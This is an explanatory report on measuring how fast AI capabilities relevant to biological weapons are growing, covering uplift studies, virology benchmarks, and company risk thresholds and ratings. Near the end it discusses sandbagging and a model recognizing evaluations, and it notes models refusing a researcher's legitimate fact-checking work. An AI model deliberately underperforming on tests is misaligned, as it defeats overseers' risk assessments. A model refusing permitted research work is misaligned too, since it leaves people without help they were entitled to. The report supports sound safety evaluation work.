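# How fast frontier AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons are advancing

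## What the 2025 safety report found

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have improved at biology, among other fields. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge behind a vaccine or a drug can also help someone make a weapon. Developers and government institutes therefore test new models for skills relevant to biological weapons. How fast those skills grow matters because safeguards and laws take time to put in place.

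The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 reviews existing research and recommends no policies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report and led 96 experts, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Section 2.1.4 covers biological and chemical attacks. Language models had become much better within a few months at answering questions about weapons, but nobody had published a test of how this affected a person's work in a laboratory.

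### Uplift, benchmarks and the stages of a weapon

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Measuring it requires human participants. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a study in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with help from the internet, GPT-4o (released in May 2024), or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Luca Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, puts novices' scores at 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with the model, an uplift of roughly 30 to 40 percentage points. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Similarly, marginal risk is the risk a new tool adds to that of existing technology.

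A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, given to many models to compare their results. It needs no human participants and researchers can rerun it on every new model, so it is the natural way to measure how fast capabilities are advancing. But a benchmark score describes only the model and doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps the people using it.

Bengio uses "novice" for someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant discipline and "expert" for someone with a PhD or more. The concern is that a novice might gain access to a weapon that already exists, while an expert might make one with less effort or design a more harmful one.

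Making and using a biological weapon involves several stages: planning, acquiring materials, designing, building and testing in a laboratory, producing in quantity and in a usable form, and release. Language models can help most directly with the stages that consist of reading and writing. In the later stages, even state programs have failed at mass production, at keeping the product stable and at dispersing it. A model's good score on questions about one stage is therefore weak evidence that someone could complete all of them.

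### From GPT-4o to o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, first as o1-preview. It belonged to a new kind of model that works through intermediate steps before answering. The most striking result in Bengio's report is o1's 80% accuracy on questions about the release stage, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes what is probably the same test or a close relative, since the stage names match those in the 2025 report. The test consists of long-form questions on five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. A model writes an answer, and a second model, a version of o1-preview, grades it against a detailed rubric. OpenAI checked the grader's agreement with a biosecurity expert. The test measures whether a model can gather and combine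 information.

In the report's other results, evaluators rated o1's written plans above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time, and the plans included details the evaluators could not find online. They preferred o1's laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-4's. Accuracy at spotting errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

These were real changes from the year before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes two early studies of uplift. An OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and an exercise by the research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a language model. Still, a preference for one document over another is only a judgment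 about text, because nobody carried out the instructions to see which worked better. Bengio adds that models often left out critical safety information, which could cause serious accidents.

The gain also depended heavily on the test. Righetti collected the scores of o1-preview on several other benchmarks, most of them from a nearly finished version of the model:

| What the test measures | GPT-4o | o1 or o1-preview | Human experts | Source |
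|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers about the release stage | 15% | 80% | no figure | Bengio |
| Finding what is wrong in a laboratory protocol, multiple choice (ProtocolQA) | 57% | 74.5%; final version 81% | about 79%, with internet | Righetti |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 66.7% | 69.1% | no figure | Righetti |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 17% | 36% | about 38%, estimated | Righetti |
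| Predicting the results of multi-step DNA experiments, multiple choice | apparently 39.4% | 39.4% | 60% | Righetti |

Tacit knowledge, in the third row, is practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. It is the kind of knowledge most often cited as the barrier for novices, and o1-preview scored only slightly higher on it than GPT-4o. Even that small gain may come from the scoring method. In its GPT-4o document, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 69% on a test with the same description, using the consensus of ten answers. o1-preview did no better than that.

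Government testers also saw a modest change. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published in December 2024 by the US and UK AI safety institutes, compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, the US institute found o1 "generally comparable" to the best of these models. Its score rose when testers gave it bioinformatics software, particularly on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences. The version they tested had trouble calling tools, so a better-tuned one might have scored higher.

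Most plausibly, o1 improved a great deal at writing long, complete answers and less at picking the right option from a list. Writing them is a real capability that planning needs, but the rise from 15% to 80% is not a good measure of how fast the field is advancing.

### Why OpenAI moved its rating to "medium"

OpenAI concluded that its o1 models could help experts with operational planning for reproducing known biological threats, so it raised o1's rating from "low" to "medium". On the company's scale, "medium" means that a model gives meaningful help to existing experts, and "high" means that it helps enough for someone with basic training to reproduce such a threat.

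OpenAI did not measure o1's usefulness to novices, though it had reported that comparison for GPT-4o the month before. It rated o1's risk below "high", reasoning that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before the study was finished and relied instead on three multiple-choice tests: ProtocolQA, the tacit knowledge questions and the DNA experiments.

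Righetti, whose employer had funded two of those tests, objects that they could support the conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview clearly failed them. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as experts with Google. OpenAI published no expert score for the tacit knowledge test, so outsiders could not tell whether 69% was a failure. Only the DNA questions showed a clear gap, and FutureHouse built those to test help for professional biologists, so they are a poor guide to what a beginner needs. The objection seems right, but it leaves open whether o1 would have helped a novice, and the "medium" rating should be read with that uncertainty in mind.

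Inconsistent baselines add to the doubt. In OpenAI's September document, GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on long-form threat questions, but in the August document, novices using it scored 50–70%. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between the two documents; Righetti could find no statement either way. If it did not, a person asking follow-up questions can get far more out of a model than its score when working alone suggests.

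### Why the report gave no rate of progress

Measuring a rate of progress requires giving several successive models the same test and scoring it the same way each time. Below the chart showing the jump to o1, Bengio warns that standardized benchmarks were lacking, and that researchers calculated accuracy inconsistently and had not consistently repeated the few comparable tasks over time. Two scores are too few to establish a trend. From May to September, the release-stage score rose by about 16 points a month, a pace that would have taken it past 100% within another six weeks. The tacit knowledge score rose by about 0.6 points a month over the same period. On questions about mass production, o1 had already reached 100%, so later models could not show improvement.

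The comparison groups also varied. In some evaluations "novices" were members of the public, and in others they were people with a biology degree. "Experts" might have a new PhD or decades of practice, and some studies defined neither term. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Two studies of the same model could therefore find different uplift just because they recruited different people.

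Much of the remaining evidence was secret. Governments and companies withhold information about malicious actors, the technical bottlenecks those actors face, and some safety assessments, because publishing it could point someone toward a better method. Outsiders had no details of the o1 tests on mass production and release, so Bengio could not say how well the tests captured the practical difficulties. The British institute tested o1's biology skills but did not publish its findings.

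The law also limits testing. Countries that have signed the Biological Weapons Convention must prevent the development of such weapons, and a study that helped volunteers toward a real one could break that treaty or national security law. Researchers use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. At the time of the 2025 report, no one had publicly released an evaluation, even with substitute tasks, of how well novices do laboratory work under a model's instruction. Bengio therefore called the credibility of the laboratory risk "an area of substantial debate".

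### What the 2026 edition changed

Writing on the report stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced o3, which had much stronger scores in science and programming. Bengio, the report's chair, added a note asking readers to bear this in mind in every risk assessment that followed. By October 2025 he and the new lead writers had given up on a yearly schedule and issued an interim update. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", based on evidence it described as limited and contested.

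The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Its section on biological and chemical risks states that AI systems "now match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The new chart shows scores as a percentage of expert performance, instead of the percentage of questions a model got right, as in 2025. The leading models approach or pass 100% of expert performance on a range of tests.

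In January 2025, Bengio wrote that fast-rising scores made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". A second change was that, a year later, this doubt applied to models already on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each released one during 2025 with extra safeguards as a precaution. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed the risk.

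*Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, a February 2026 commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the earlier concerns as having "materialized into concrete developments". That fits the benchmark scores and the new safeguards, but it goes beyond the section's judgment that the evidence on uplift is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on stand-in tasks for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they had few and perhaps unrepresentative participants and used models that were soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues want larger trials before treating the newer result as settled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped to fund one whose results were not yet out.

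The 2026 edition still gives no figure for how much the risk has grown. It reports uncertainty about whether current evaluations overstate or understate the danger, partly because they test one tool at a time while a real user could combine several. It also does not settle whether AI mainly speeds up experts or makes the work possible for novices. Later evidence points to a large effect on work done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review still finds the evidence on physical laboratory work mixed.

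## Measuring the pace with repeated tests

When Bengio's first report went to press, biology had no standard test that researchers repeated on each new model. It now has an imperfect one, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratory work. The biosecurity organization SecureBio published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025 and has kept giving it to new models.

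### How SecureBio built the VCT

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai explains that SecureBio designs each test to measure one specific capability, so that a set of tests can cover a whole route to harm. The VCT measures troubleshooting. Each question describes a situation in a virology lab, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 221 with an image and 101 in text only. It also excluded a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are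 standard ones that researchers use every day, so a high score is evidence that a model can give skilled help with virology in general.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommended format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Someone guessing at random would succeed on average once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

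For the human baseline, virologists answered questions that SecureBio had matched to their stated areas of expertise. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and they had not written or reviewed the questions they got. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio attributes this surprisingly low score to the answer key, which records answers that several virologists agreed on but that individual experts were bad at predicting. "Better than an expert" on the VCT therefore means better than one virologist working alone. In a real laboratory people ask their colleagues, so a good research group might do much better than 22%.

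The first model to outscore the median expert virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, 14 months before the test came out. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and o1 outscored 89%.

### From 43.8% to 61%

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, when the test came out. A year later, between April 2 and 9, 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest score, about 61%, for a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and a public tracker, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, give some of the scores in between.

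| Model | Date | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | SecureBio |

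The score rose by about 17 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of 0.9 points a month. The pace slowed from about 1.7 points a month in the half-year before o3 to 0.7 in the year after it, then rose to 1.3 from April to November 2026.

The same progress looks slower when measured by errors. The share of questions that the best model got wrong fell by about 31%, from 56.2% to about 39% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

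The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences in accuracy. If a question has six statements, and getting one right doesn't affect the chance of getting the next one right, a person who judges 78% of single statements correctly will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, like the average expert. At 87% per statement the score rises to about 44%, and at 92% to about 61%. Real questions vary in length and their statements are related, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that fairly small gains in judgment could produce a large rise in the score.

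### How comparable the scores are

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, including how they ran them. These details matter because the same model can get quite different scores. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology (WCB), a test of 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The finished model may have been better than the early version, or SecureBio may have run the test differently. The six-point difference is as large as the gap between many successive models.

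Mixing versions of a test causes a similar problem. Some developers test models on only the text questions of the VCT, on which experts averaged 21.1%, and those results do not belong in the same series as results from the full set.

Refusals are harder to deal with. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many biology questions look dangerous. If a tester counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the score understates a well-guarded model's ability. The usual remedy is a refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows that on medical benchmarks where Claude Fable 5 refused a noticeable share of questions, this correction moved it from last of four models to first.

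But excluding refusals can overstate a model's ability, because the questions it answers may be easier than those it declines. Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right. Its score is 45.5% if refusals count as errors and 70% if they are excluded. It would have scored 80.5% if it had answered every refused question correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got the best score on one SecureBio test when refusals were excluded, but it had refused over 90% of the questions, so the score is very weak evidence of its ability. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that every model answered.

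Even deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgment. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 sometimes stated a refusal on multi-step tasks but then gave part of the answer.

Refusals alone are unlikely to explain the rise on the VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is a refusal-corrected score, while SecureBio described o3's 43.8% as accuracy on the whole benchmark. For refusals to account for the whole difference, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to decline about 28% of the questions and be unable to answer any of them. But the version that scored 61% refused only about 2% of requests on a much more hazardous SecureBio test. It also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio made harder to pass by shortcuts, so clever guessing probably does not explain the rise either.

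Scores also vary by chance. SecureBio runs each model at least ten times, and repeated runs of GPT-5.5 gave a margin of only 0.3 points. The choice of the 322 questions adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.7 points at a score of 61%. This error partly cancels when comparing two models that answered the same questions. The 17-point rise since o3 is much too large to be due to chance, but a three-point gap between two models could be.

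### Ability, difficulty and saturation

A score depends on the test as well as the model. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, separates the two by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task from the same results. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

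Suppose a is 1 and a model's ability grows by one unit. On a test that matched its old ability, its score rises from 50% to 73%. On a test that was two units too easy, its score rises only from 88% to 95%, and on one that was four units too easy, from 98% to 99%. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. A very hard test can also fail to distinguish between models, because they all score near zero.

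If we treat the VCT as a single task with a equal to 1, o3 was about 1.0 units above the average expert, and GPT-6.2 Astra is about 0.7 units above o3. Astra's score of 61% is still on the steep part of the curve, but the curve may flatten before 100%. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and a model that is right about those will lose points.

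Most older tests are closer to saturation. In 2025, Lenni Justen ran 27 models from the previous three years on eight biology benchmarks. Over those three years, the best score on the text part of the VCT more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts. The best scores more than doubled on three other tests, which covered graduate-level biology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Three widely used tests of biology and medical knowledge showed signs of saturation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* also describes benchmarks saturating quickly, even those meant to capture practical laboratory skills.

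Justen also put the tests on a common scale by dividing a model's lead over the average expert by the gap between the average expert and a perfect score. Zero is therefore expert level and one is perfect. On the full VCT, o3 scores 0.28 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.50.

New tests can make further gains measurable again for a while. Experts score under 15% on WCB, according to SecureBio's Ben Mueller. But Donoughe argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts cannot write reliable answer keys for problems that models solve better than they do. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then checking the predictions against those results. This would not work for judging a new idea or theory, whose value may take years to become clear.

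### Combining many tests into one score

No single benchmark lasts long enough to measure several years of progress, but overlapping benchmarks can do so together. If an older model took tests A and B, and a newer one took B and C, their scores on B make it possible to place all three tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 general benchmarks. It applied the formula above to whole tests instead of single questions, and found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. The scale has no natural zero, so the paper set one benchmark's difficulty to zero and measured everything else from there. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method.

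SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index (BCI) applies this method to biology, combining several benchmarks into a single score for each model. SecureBio runs the tests with identical settings and publishes the scores on a dashboard that covers more than three years and nine companies.

The BCI has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky tasks. The BCI therefore counts refusals against a model, unlike the corrected VCT scores. A lower score can mean that a developer has improved its safeguards, and it is a poor guide to what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

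A combined score has two other weaknesses. First, it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. Second, its units don't correspond to any particular real-world ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes this point about Epoch's index. It also applies to the BCI, since nobody can say what an extra point would let a person do in a laboratory.

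*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, used item response theory to examine what models can newly do. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains come mainly from difficult tasks. This is partly inevitable, since a model cannot improve on a task it already solves every time. But an average over all the tasks will understate recent progress, because it includes solved tasks on which scores can no longer rise. The difficult tasks are also the ones "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", which makes the finding more worrying, though benchmark data cannot confirm that relevance.

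### What other tests show

The British government also tracks progress over time, using tests that developers have not seen in full. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. One private set has more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. Models scored about 23% in 2022, which is about 40% below that baseline, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61%, about 60% above it.

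A model's percentage improvement over a baseline depends on how high the baseline is. A model 23 points ahead of experts who score 38% is "60% better", but the same lead over experts who score 64% would make it only 36% better. The institute's charts also plot the best score so far, so the line can never go down, even when a new model does worse.

Subject to those cautions, models overtook experts first on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, then on written troubleshooting in the middle of that year, and on troubleshooting with photographs only in mid-2025. The institute used two AI graders to score protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked some of them in a laboratory. It also found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as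 high for non-experts using AI as for those using only the internet. Designing a complete piece of engineered DNA from start to finish was still too hard for the models.

All these tests require an answer or a document. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can search the web, run software and correct their own work. It gave eight models three tasks and compared them with biologists who could program and had a PhD or equivalent experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task. Scores include partial credit.

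| Task | Experts' average | Range of model scores | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces that join into a longer sequence | 33% | 70–100% | three models refused over half |
| Getting around the screening of DNA orders | 22% | 39–78% | three refused everything, one over 90% |
| Writing code for a laboratory robot | 20% | 51–100% | rare |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task, but only four of the eight models gave enough answers on the screening task to judge. The models also did worst on this task, which, unlike the other two, does not draw on methods with plenty of published instructions.

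The human scores are probably too low. Only 9 to 13 people did each task, and all three tasks required code, which most biologists would not use for them. Experts would normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that people fell behind most consistently on coding. Outside the simulation, a robot running code from an older OpenAI model assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, with a person supplying photographs and passing error messages back to the model. Two newer models have perfect scores on the robot-coding task, so it can no longer measure improvement among the best models.

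### The latest model

SecureBio published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2, 2026. The model scored about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both versions of the VCT, and slightly higher on a test about work with human pathogens. It scored lower on WCB and on a test of molecular biology methods. On a harder version of the screening task, with safeguards removed, it scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. When it rebuilt published biological AI tools, its versions reached between 78% and 107% of the originals' performance.

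SecureBio describes this as "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". If ability were a single number, a better model should improve on every test where scores can still rise, so either the gains are narrow or most of these differences are too small to mean much. But VCT scores rose from 43.8% to 61% without a sudden jump, mostly in steps of three or four points.

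## Judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold

Companies define capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they must add stronger safeguards to a model. A threshold describes what a person could do with the model's help. Benchmarks such as the VCT do not measure this, so as scores gradually rise, the developer has to judge whether a high score means that the model has crossed the threshold.

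### How the companies define their thresholds

OpenAI uses two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. The safety report, or system card, for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) defines a model as High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

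Anthropic names its levels after the safeguards they trigger. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or make and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy in force in May 2025, the next threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state program with its own experts, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic expected models that reached this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards.

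Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In mid-2025, a model would reach the relevant level if it could significantly help an actor with few resources with dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The company also sets an early-warning threshold below this level so it has time to investigate.

All three companies are concerned first with people who have little skill or money, but their risk levels are not equivalent. OpenAI's High level covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's ASL-3 also covers deploying it, a separate and difficult stage. At the highest levels, a model that only sped up a state program's existing work might cross Anthropic's threshold without being Critical on OpenAI's scale.

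### Ruling a danger in or out

To judge whether a model is dangerous, a developer needs evidence of whether people can carry out the harmful task with the model's help. This evidence is often inconclusive, so the developer can neither confirm the danger nor rule it out.

Benchmarks are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Epoch AI argues that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help a beginner much, but one that can answer them may still teach badly, or the beginner may fail for other reasons.

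Failing a benchmark can be stronger evidence about a model's risk than passing it. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A model that could help would pass the benchmark 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time. Failing would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3%, while passing would raise it only to about 28%.

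As models improve, nearly all of them pass the capability tests, so developers no longer get the failing scores that would have reassured them. Developers can then be unable to rule out a danger even though they have little direct evidence for it.

Whether a 28% chance justifies stronger safeguards depends on how severe the possible harm is and what drawbacks the safeguards have. If the possible harm is mass death, a much smaller chance could be enough. But safeguards also create problems, including for people who study these risks. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, says he asked AI agents to check the facts in his long review of research on AI and biosecurity. Nearly every model refused, and he ended up doing the work by hand.

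### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" because the model's relevant knowledge and skills had kept improving. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not met even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk.

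In June, OpenAI said it expected to face the same decision. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that some successors of o3 would probably reach the High threshold. *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company was worried about models helping novices, and did not yet expect models to create entirely new biological threats.

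A month later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several improvements could together move a model past it, even if each looked minor.

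The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It did better than them at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. SecureBio's testers found it roughly as good as o3 except on tasks that required combining many sources. On ten such questions, chosen because o3 usually failed them, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

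OpenAI also had seven outside experts each spend three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields, because those people already had laboratory experience and judgment. Its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. This is evidence that the model can give useful help, but the people it would help most are not novices.

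In August, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the company's early-warning threshold for these weapons. It did not conclude that the model had reached the critical capability level itself, but released it with extra safeguards as a precaution. The same month, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same basis as ChatGPT agent.

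*Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI's decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence as the kind of approach that emerging technologies require. OpenAI's argument about small steps is sound, because a company that compared each model only with the last one might never find a reason to act. But that argument makes the date of the decision somewhat arbitrary. In the summer of 2025, three companies could no longer rule out the danger, but the models may have become dangerous earlier, later or not at all.

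### Why OpenAI still rates its models High

The threshold decisions for OpenAI's newest models rest on more detailed tests. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It therefore compares models with experts on four tests of those skills. GPT-6 Astra's results were:

| Test | Threshold | Score, refusals counted as errors | Score, refusals counted as successes |
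|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT), 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols, 108 open questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols, 156 short-answer questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because it wants an upper limit on what the model could do. The scores in that column differ from refusal-corrected scores, which leave out refused questions. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High.

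Only the tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The percentages imply that the model got 38 questions right and six wrong, and refused 16. To reach 80%, it needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly. It got 86% of the questions it answered right, so it would probably have reached 80% if the refused questions were only as hard as the others, but the most hazardous questions may also be the hardest.

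The choice of threshold matters as much. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI uses 80%, the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. On most of the other tests, it uses the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile. In 2025, OpenAI put the 80th-percentile score on the tacit knowledge test at 63%, and every model it tested at the time scored between 63% and 80%. All of those models therefore fell short of the threshold OpenAI uses for this test but would have reached the one it uses for most of the others.

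OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests because models may have saturated them. It says further wet-lab trials, in which people do physical laboratory work, could change its conclusion. The High rating therefore remains a precaution, as it was in 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which both meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, found that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for the High threshold and risen slightly overall on those for Critical. He doubts that the models are Critical in biology but is "not so confident that they don't" deserve the rating.

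Part of that doubt concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated, though this does not show that it sandbagged on biology. Benchmarks are most useful when a low score rules out a danger, but a low score can do that only if the model was trying.

### How far the models are from Critical

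For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tests whether models can predict the results of biological experiments. An expert designing something new would need less trial and error with a model that predicted well. Three of the four tests use unpublished data, so a model cannot simply look up the answers. No model has passed any of them:

| What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
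|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus's shell package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which virus proteins let a virus into which mammals' cells | Combined score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | Negative log-likelihood, lower is better | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 |

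GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than its predecessor on only one test, and did worse on the last. A model scores higher on the last test when it gives higher probabilities to the mutations that later appeared. If the score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to each mutation, GPT-6 Astra gave these mutations, on average, about 1/24 of the probability needed to pass.

These thresholds are rough. OpenAI says most of them were difficult to set, and for the three new tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also harmless substitutes, so failing them does not prove that a model would fail at a more dangerous one. On an older test of protein binding, which OpenAI is now retiring, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. GPT-6 Astra is newer and generally stronger, so its lower score is probably due to the test or how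 the model approached it, rather than a loss of all its knowledge of proteins.

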